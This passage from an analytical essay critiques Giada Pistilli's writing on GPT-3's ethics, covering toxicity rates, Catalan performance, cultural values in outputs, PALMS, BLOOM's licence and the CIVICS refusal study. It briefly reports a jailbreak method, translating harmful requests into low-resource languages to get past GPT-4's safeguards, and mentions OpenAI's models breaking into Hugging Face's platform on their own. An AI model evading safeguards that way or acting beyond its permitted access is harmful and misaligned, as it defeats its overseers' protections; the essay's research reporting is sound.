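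Developers have since reduced such rates a great deal. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 gave toxic continuations to 0.73% of the prompts from Gehman's collection, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. A model with a low average rate can still do badly in difficult cases. In October 2025 OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on conversations about suicide and self-harm chosen for their difficulty, and 91% of the replies met its standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Pistilli was right that the risk would not disappear, but this alone is a poor reason to reject a model. It also matters how common and how serious the failures are, as with the side effects of a medicine.

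### English, and what GPT-3 could do in Catalan

Filters and other safeguards may also work less well outside English. Pistilli mentions Frances Haugen's testimony that a lack of moderation tools in other languages let Facebook's users post material that broke the company's rules. Language models turned out to have a similar problem. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. When they tried each request in several of these languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English.

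Pistilli's main evidence on language is the make-up of GPT-3's training data. About 93% of the words were English, followed by French (1.8%), German (1.5%), Spanish (0.8%) and Italian (0.6%). By comparison, English made up about 45% of the web in 2021, according to figures that Johnson and colleagues collected, and is the first language of only about 5% of the world's population. But the training data was so large that even the French share came to roughly 3.5 billion words.

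To show that the imbalance matters in practice, Pistilli says that GPT-3 "works poorly in minority languages such as Catalan", but the study she cites found nearly the opposite. In *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models*, Armengol-Estapé, de Gibert Bonet and Melero (2021) report "outstanding performance" in Catalan, particularly in writing. They had expected much less because Catalan made up only 0.018% of the training words, or about 35 million.

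They mixed 60 sentences that GPT-3 had written in response to Catalan headlines with 60 from real news articles. Three people rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and correctness. GPT-3's sentences averaged 3.83 and the journalists' 4.49. A third of GPT-3's sentences scored above the journalists' average, though 13% scored 2 or less and contained gibberish, often a mixture of Catalan and English. GPT-3 even wrote in the Valencian variety of Catalan when given a headline about Valencia.

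It did worse on 1,060 questions about short passages. The usual measure, F1, combines precision (the share of words in the answer that are correct) with recall (the share of the reference answer that it includes):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

GPT-3 scored 38.4 out of 100, while two smaller models scored about 67. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues warn that these scores are not directly comparable, because they had trained the smaller models on Catalan questions and gave GPT-3 no examples. An answer's format also affects its score. Asked how many points a team's defence had given up, GPT-3 replied "308 punts". If the reference answer is just "308", this sensible reply has a precision of one half and a recall of one, so it scores only 67.

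Other results in the Catalan study would have supported Pistilli's argument better. Only the largest version of GPT-3 was usable in Catalan (the next largest scored 16.7 on the questions), so Catalan speakers had to buy the most expensive version. They also paid more per sentence than English speakers, because GPT-3 split Catalan into more fragments and OpenAI charged by the fragment. The results cannot represent all minority languages, because Catalan benefits from its similarity to Spanish and French.

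Language models no longer do clearly better in English on every test. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three models short yes-or-no puzzles in 12 languages. One puzzle says that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. None of the models did best in English. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 92% of the time in Catalan, 82% in English and 59% in Japanese, while native speakers scored 94% or more in every language. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 51% in Japanese, about the same as guessing.

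The models tended to do well in languages close to Spanish. Having few speakers lowered performance more in languages with other scripts, which suggests that the main divide is no longer between English and everything else. But Moskvina and colleagues tested only a few kinds of sentence on three models, all since replaced by newer ones. Their results may be of little use in predicting how well a model handles tasks such as drafting a contract in Greek.

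### Does GPT-3 have American values?

Pistilli calls the risk of promoting an American monoculture "indisputable", but figures on training data don't settle the matter. Her fear is about the opinions a model expresses, and a model can write excellent Catalan while expressing opinions that few Catalans hold. English text also isn't necessarily American, since most English speakers live outside the United States.

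Johnson and colleagues tested this idea soon afterwards. They came from more than ten countries and chose texts from cultures they knew, mostly political texts that expressed a clear value. They asked GPT-3 to summarise each text, sometimes in words a second-grader could follow, and ran each test three to five times. Then they judged whether the summaries still expressed that value.

One text was from an Australian firearms law, which treats owning a gun as a privilege that depends on public safety. GPT-3's output described the law as a first step towards the confiscation of all firearms and "the end of the right to self-defense", and included a call for Australians to have their representatives vote against it. Another text was from a 2015 speech in which Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, spoke sympathetically about refugees. GPT-3 summarised it as a list of three statements in favour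 of limiting immigration. In almost every set of runs, at least one output changed a value expressed in the original text, and more often two or three did.

GPT-3 preserved the values of some texts, including a speech by Tarana Burke, the founder of the #MeToo movement, and a Colombian Indigenous manifesto, which it mostly just repeated. It did best on a UNESCO text about AI and climate change. It completely lost the message of a speech by Malcolm X, who was American, so foreign origin can't fully explain these failures.

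It is hard to imagine an Australian civil servant writing the firearms summary, but the study was a weak test of whether GPT-3 favoured American values in general. The researchers picked the texts, knew the hypothesis and judged the results themselves. They did not count how many changes went in an American direction. It is also easy to find at least one changed output in a set. If GPT-3 distorted 30% of its summaries, five runs would include at least one distortion 83% of the time, by the same formula as for harmful replies.

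Johnson and colleagues compared GPT-3's outputs with public opinion, often using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The comparison doesn't always support them. Only 32% of Americans surveyed said that immigration increases unemployment, and 45% said that employers should put citizens first, so GPT-3's list resembles one side of an American argument more than a national consensus. GPT-3 may also have been imitating the way people argue online, or have been bad at summarising. A fairer test would use judges who did not know where each text came from, and would include texts with typically American values to see whether GPT-3 distorted them less. Johnson and colleagues call their work exploratory, and it should be treated that way.

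Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, used a better design. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, 13 questions from international surveys about whether acts such as divorce, tax evasion and political violence can be justified. They asked each question ten times in each language and compared the average with the answers of people in the countries concerned. The model's answers changed with the language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also understated the differences between Western and non-Western countries. On abortion, homosexuality and other personal matters, the answers clustered around the typical Western range.

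This is decent evidence for part of what Pistilli feared, although "American" is too narrow a description of the pattern. The pattern also varied by subject. In nearly every language, the model's answers opposed bribery and tax evasion more strongly than most populations do. Its answers on political violence differed more between countries than people's did. Vicario and colleagues studied only one model, which is now old, and their method cannot separate the influence of English training text from that of later human ratings.

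A monoculture would spread only if people also moved towards the model's opinions, and researchers cannot measure that shift by questioning the model. They would have to survey the same people in several countries before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who had not used it.

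## Who is responsible, and whose values a model should carry

Pistilli's essay contains no theory of who is responsible for acting on her concerns, so a reader has to infer one from her recommendations. She asks developers to set limits in advance and public institutions to make rules on data work. On language, she writes that "we" should integrate users' feedback as much as possible, which presumably means that users report problems and developers fix them. She wants philosophers to work with engineers, but says engineers "shouldn't make themselves out to be ethicists". She complains that most of the so-called ethicists in public debate are really computer scientists, though she gives no figures. She also expects social scientists to learn the technical details of the systems they study. She doesn't ask engineers to learn some ethics in turn, though that might do more good than telling them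 to leave the subject to others.

Pistilli assigns tasks but doesn't explain how to share the blame when something goes wrong. Suppose the hospital with the discharge leaflets used GPT-3 through a small firm's software, and a mistranslation led a patient to take ten times the right dose. OpenAI knew that its model made mistakes. The firm wrote the prompt and told the hospital that the tool was ready. A nurse was supposed to check the dose and didn't. Any of them could have prevented the harm, and each can blame the others. OpenAI can also say that it never sold GPT-3 as a medical translator, an excuse that is easier to make for a general-purpose product. A sensible rule, compatible with Pistilli's essay but not stated in it, would hold each party responsible for what it knew and could control. OpenAI would then answer for hiding a known weakness, and the firm for not testing the leaflets.

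Pistilli addressed responsibility more directly in *Stronger Together*, a later paper with three Hugging Face colleagues (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023). They observe that responsibility looks different depending on whether one considers a person's intentions, the consequences of an action or the object someone built. Anyone who regards an AI system as an autonomous agent could even hold the system accountable. Pistilli and her colleagues instead look for "morally responsible humans" who can answer for developing and deploying it. This rules out blaming the software but leaves open how to divide the blame among the humans. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's platform on their own, there was no user to share the blame.

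### Eighty examples of good behaviour

Whoever is responsible for a model also has to decide how it should behave. Solaiman and Dennison, both at OpenAI, showed in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) that the company could change GPT-3's behaviour with only 80 written answers.

The researchers chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each. On health, for example, the model should not diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatment. They then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects such as history and science and 10 on topics that GPT-3 had handled badly. A professional writer answered the questions, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on the answers. They also trained a separate copy on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to test whether good prose alone made the difference.

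To test the models, they asked 40 new questions and collected three answers to each from every model. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position on that topic, without knowing which model had written it. The largest version of GPT-3 received these average ratings:

| Topic | Original GPT-3 | After PALMS |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
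| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The average gain was about one point. An automatic detector also found less toxic language, and the copy trained on books and Wikipedia scored in between. The model lost little ability. Its largest drop on 18 tests was about two percentage points, in adding six-digit numbers.

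Some answers were still dangerous. One test question was in the voice of a child whose teacher was sexually abusing them. The original GPT-3 told the child it was not their place to question the teacher. The adjusted model recognised the abuse and suggested telling someone, but also told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice.

Pistilli accepts that PALMS reduced toxic output, but worries about which values the model then carries and passes on to its users. Johnson and colleagues raise a similar concern about the raters, of whom 74% were white and 77% were aged 25 to 44. However, the raters' task was to compare answers with a position they had been given, not to express their own values. A more diverse group might have changed the scores without making much difference to the model.

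The important choice came earlier, when two researchers wrote the positions. They drew on American and international human rights law and acknowledged their American perspective. They also asked who should set such positions and who is accountable for harmful output, so Pistilli was pressing questions they had already raised. OpenAI could not have avoided these questions by leaving GPT-3 unchanged, because the original model's output also expressed values. In one test, it generated an answer that terrorist attacks can be justified.

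### Pluralism and the values to leave out

Pistilli wants AI to do justice to the "pluralism of values" in different societies. She doesn't define the phrase in her essay, but in the study led by Johnson, she and her co-authors define value pluralism as the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and can't be reduced to one master value. Under absolutism, as they use the word, all other values derive from a single overarching one. Under relativism, the importance of values depends so heavily on culture and social context that there is no right or wrong.

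Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to tell a frightened patient the whole truth. An absolutist whose master value is happiness would ask which choice produces more of it. A relativist would ask what the local culture expects. A pluralist would say that honesty and kindness both matter, that neither is a form of the other, and that the doctor may have to give up some of one for the other.

Johnson and colleagues place pluralism between absolutism and relativism. This is slightly misleading, because absolutism in their sense is about how many basic values there are, while relativism is about what makes a value valid. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, for instance, believed in many conflicting values and still rejected relativism.

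A common objection to pluralism is that it gives developers no way to decide which values to exclude. Some people value racial purity, or keeping girls out of school, and it isn't obvious why a model that reflects diverse values should leave these out. Johnson and colleagues warn that strict relativism could encourage hate speech and climate denial, and reply that pluralism differs because it treats some morals as more "rational" than others. That distinction allows a pluralist to exclude some values but provides no test of rationality, so a powerful group could easily decide that its own morals are the rational ones.

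A better reply is that pluralism was never meant to determine on its own which values to exclude. A developer can combine it with a minimum standard, such as human rights, that excludes some values, and allow disagreement about everything else. People who reject that standard will feel that someone has imposed foreign values on them. That seems acceptable, though pluralism doesn't prevent it.

Pistilli hasn't always kept pluralism and relativism apart. She told The Good Robot that no set of values is superior to the others, and that it isn't a matter of one being right and another wrong. This was a remark in a conversation, but taken literally it is relativism, and it would make her criticism of how companies treat data workers just one opinion among many.

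### A model for every context

Pistilli proposes replacing AGI with narrow AI, so that each context could "appropriate its model and make it its own". She doesn't say whether a context is a country, a language, a profession or a single hospital. People in the same context also disagree. In the Good Robot interview, she describes French feminists as split over secularism and Muslim women's religious symbols. A model for France would have to take a side or represent both, and representing both requires much the same skill as serving several countries. If the majority controlled the local model, a French monoculture could replace the American one.

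Small communities also have less text and less money for training their own models. PALMS suggests that each community could more cheaply adapt a general model with a few dozen answers of its own. Solaiman and Dennison thought that making such datasets for many peoples would still be difficult. They also warned that the method might work poorly for cultures that barely appear in the original training data, the same cultures that general models already serve worst.

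More recent research tries to steer one model towards different values on request. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, specify a set of values *a* and a desired strength *λ* for each. If *x* is the question and *y* the model's response, the steering succeeds when the measured strength *I* of every value is close to its target:

$$I(y\mid x,a_i)\approx\lambda_i\quad\text{for every }i$$

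A user might ask for strong benevolence and a little respect for tradition, for example. In tests on ten models, Kim and colleagues found that control was uneven and that a strongly requested value could dominate the others. Measuring the result was also hard. When several language models scored the same texts directly, they disagreed 48% of the time on whether a text supported or opposed a value. Having them rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%, which is still high for checking whether the steering worked.

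Steering could provide much of the variety that Pistilli wants without a separate model for each context. But it wouldn't give communities a model of their own, because whoever runs the model would still decide which values people can choose.

### Hugging Face's newsletters

In Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022), an open group of staff offered "no global list of values" and promised to share its thinking project by project. The group still named collaboration, responsibility and transparency as the company's founding values. Hugging Face later sorted projects on its platform into six categories of ethical work, including "consentful" and "sustainable", which is close to a list of values. But the staff did not set a single ranking of these values for every situation. In their fifth newsletter (2023), they described ethics as a vocabulary of values that people can use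 to discuss a conflict without agreeing on how to settle it.

The group considered it critical not to be a dedicated team, because everyone in the company should share responsibility for ethics. Pistilli's essay instead emphasizes keeping the expertise of philosophers and engineers distinct. The two views can coexist, just as a hospital expects every nurse to prevent infections and still employs infection specialists. Hugging Face had a similar arrangement, with Pistilli as its Principal Ethicist. But if ethics is everyone's job, nobody may have the authority to stop a harmful project, and the first newsletter doesn't name anyone who had it.

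Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, deals with the risks of sharing models openly. Irene Solaiman, who had led the PALMS work at OpenAI, was its lead author and Pistilli its second. They acknowledge that openness means "less risk control". Users can report a harmful model, and the company can then make it less visible, ask its owner to restrict access, or disable it. But Hugging Face can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Openness also lets people inspect a model and adapt it to their own language without asking the developer, which suits Pistilli's proposal well.

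### BLOOM's charter, licence and model card

BigScience, the project whose ethical charter Pistilli led, is the most detailed example of this project-by-project approach. Its members released BLOOM, a multilingual language model, in July 2022, together with documents that Pistilli and colleagues treat as parts of one system. The charter sets out how people ought to use the technology, the licence what they may do with it, and the model card what it can do. One of BigScience's values, reproducibility, shows how they fit together:

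1. In the charter, members undertook to make their experiments reproducible. They treated reproducibility as valuable in itself and transparency as a means to it. A charter alone is hard to enforce.
2. In the licence, they turned this aim into a legal permission. Anyone may study, copy, modify and share BLOOM for free, provided that they respect 13 restrictions on its use and pass these on to their own users. This combination of open access and forbidden uses makes it a responsible AI licence, or RAIL.
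3. In the model card, they described what someone would need to repeat the training, including the 384 specialised chips that BigScience used on a French public supercomputer.

The card also shows the limits of the value, since everyone is allowed to reproduce BLOOM but very few people have 384 such chips. Pistilli and colleagues consider this an advantage of their system, because technical facts can lead people to reconsider the charter. They give no example of BigScience revising it.

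Responsibility changed more between the charter and the licence. The charter holds contributors responsible for their work, individually and collectively. Under the licence, users are accountable for the text they generate, and contributors owe no damages unless the law requires it or they agree to it in writing. Such terms are normal for free software, and volunteers might not have joined without them, but they leave most of the legal risk to users even though the contributors accepted moral responsibility.

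If the hospital wanted to translate its leaflets with BLOOM, the two later documents would give it different guidance. The licence forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, a ban that probably doesn't cover translation. The model card puts all biomedical use out of scope. Only the licence is a contract, so the hospital could ignore the card's warning without clearly breaking the licence.

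A licence also needs someone to enforce it, which Pistilli and colleagues don't discuss because the law varies so much between countries. A volunteer project is unlikely to sue a spammer it can't identify. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but this is of little use when BLOOM runs on the spammer's own computer. The licence's restrictions may still influence companies that care about the law. They also set out which values BigScience chose to exclude. Its members wrote that they did not aim to impose their values on users, yet they banned harassment, discrimination and machine-written text that isn't clearly labelled.

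BLOOM was a general-purpose model. It had 176 billion parameters, could write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and could attempt tasks it had not been explicitly trained for. BigScience's stated purpose was to enable public research on language models, but its list of intended uses was "not exhaustive". Pistilli's argument about undefined goals therefore applies to BLOOM too, and she was working on the project around the time she wrote the essay. Her work there suggests a more moderate view than the essay does, namely that a general model can be acceptable if its developers document it, include more languages and forbid some harmful uses.

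### Testing models on contested statements

A charter can't show which values a model expresses. Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) built the *CIVICS* dataset to investigate this, partly in response to the earlier study of GPT-3's "American accent". They collected 699 statements in English, French, German, Italian and Turkish, from nine national contexts. The statements came from governments, political parties, news agencies and campaign groups, and concerned immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. Five team members labelled the values in each statement, guided by human rights documents. All five were white and lived in the US, the UK or the EU, so the labels reflected a limited range of perspectives, as the PALMS ratings did.

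One experiment compared how likely a model was to continue with "yes" or "no" when a prompt asked whether it agreed with a statement. The prompt had six wordings, half of which asked instead whether the statement was wrong, because models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The most common result was neutral, followed by agreement, and larger models took a side more often.

Pistilli and colleagues also asked five chat models whether each statement was true and had them explain their answers. The models refused to answer 351 times, and 257 of these refusals came from Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen refused about 20% of the time, compared with 2% for the other models. Statements on LGBTQI rights led to 110 refusals, the most of any topic, and Pistilli and colleagues conclude that the models treated this topic and immigration as especially sensitive. But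 the dataset has more statements on some topics than on others. After accounting for this difference, the refusal rate was about 6% for LGBTQI rights, immigration and disability rights, and 5% for social welfare.

The effect of language is clearer, because the researchers could use the same statements in translation. The models refused to respond to German statements 29 times in German and 77 times in English, and to Italian statements 23 times in Italian and 52 times in English. Developers may have trained these models to refuse mainly in English, which would also help explain why safeguards often fail in other languages.

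The models' agreement is harder to interpret. Llama, a model from Meta, called both a statement by the far-right party Alternative for Germany and one by the Italian gay rights group Arcigay true. It may simply tend to agree with statements, and this experiment didn't use the reversed wordings that could have tested for that. Some disagreements between models were about facts, such as which country's surrogacy law applied. One of the five models, Command-R, also classified all the answers, including its own. CIVICS is good evidence that models handle the same contested statement differently, but much weaker evidence about which culture's values they carry.

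Pistilli and colleagues advise against using CIVICS to promote particular values. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) likewise argues that tests should reveal a model's values rather than prescribe them. She compared the spread of a Google model's answers with answers from the World Values Survey. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. This is only one question, but the result counts against expecting an American company's model to have typically American values. To decide whether Google should change the model, somebody would still have to take a position on which values a model should carry, as Solaiman and Dennison did.

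By October 2025, when Hugging Face's Machine Learning and Society team published the retrospective *3+ Years of ML and Society at Hugging Face*, its members were also studying what people hand over to AI. Earlier that year, Margaret Mitchell, Pistilli and two colleagues had argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks grow as people give up control. Pistilli also helped to create a test of how chatbots respond to users who treat them as companions. Her essay and the team's work share a concern for context and plural values, as one would expect since she contributed to both. *Stronger Together* doesn't cite the essay, and there is no evidence that the essay shaped the team's approach.
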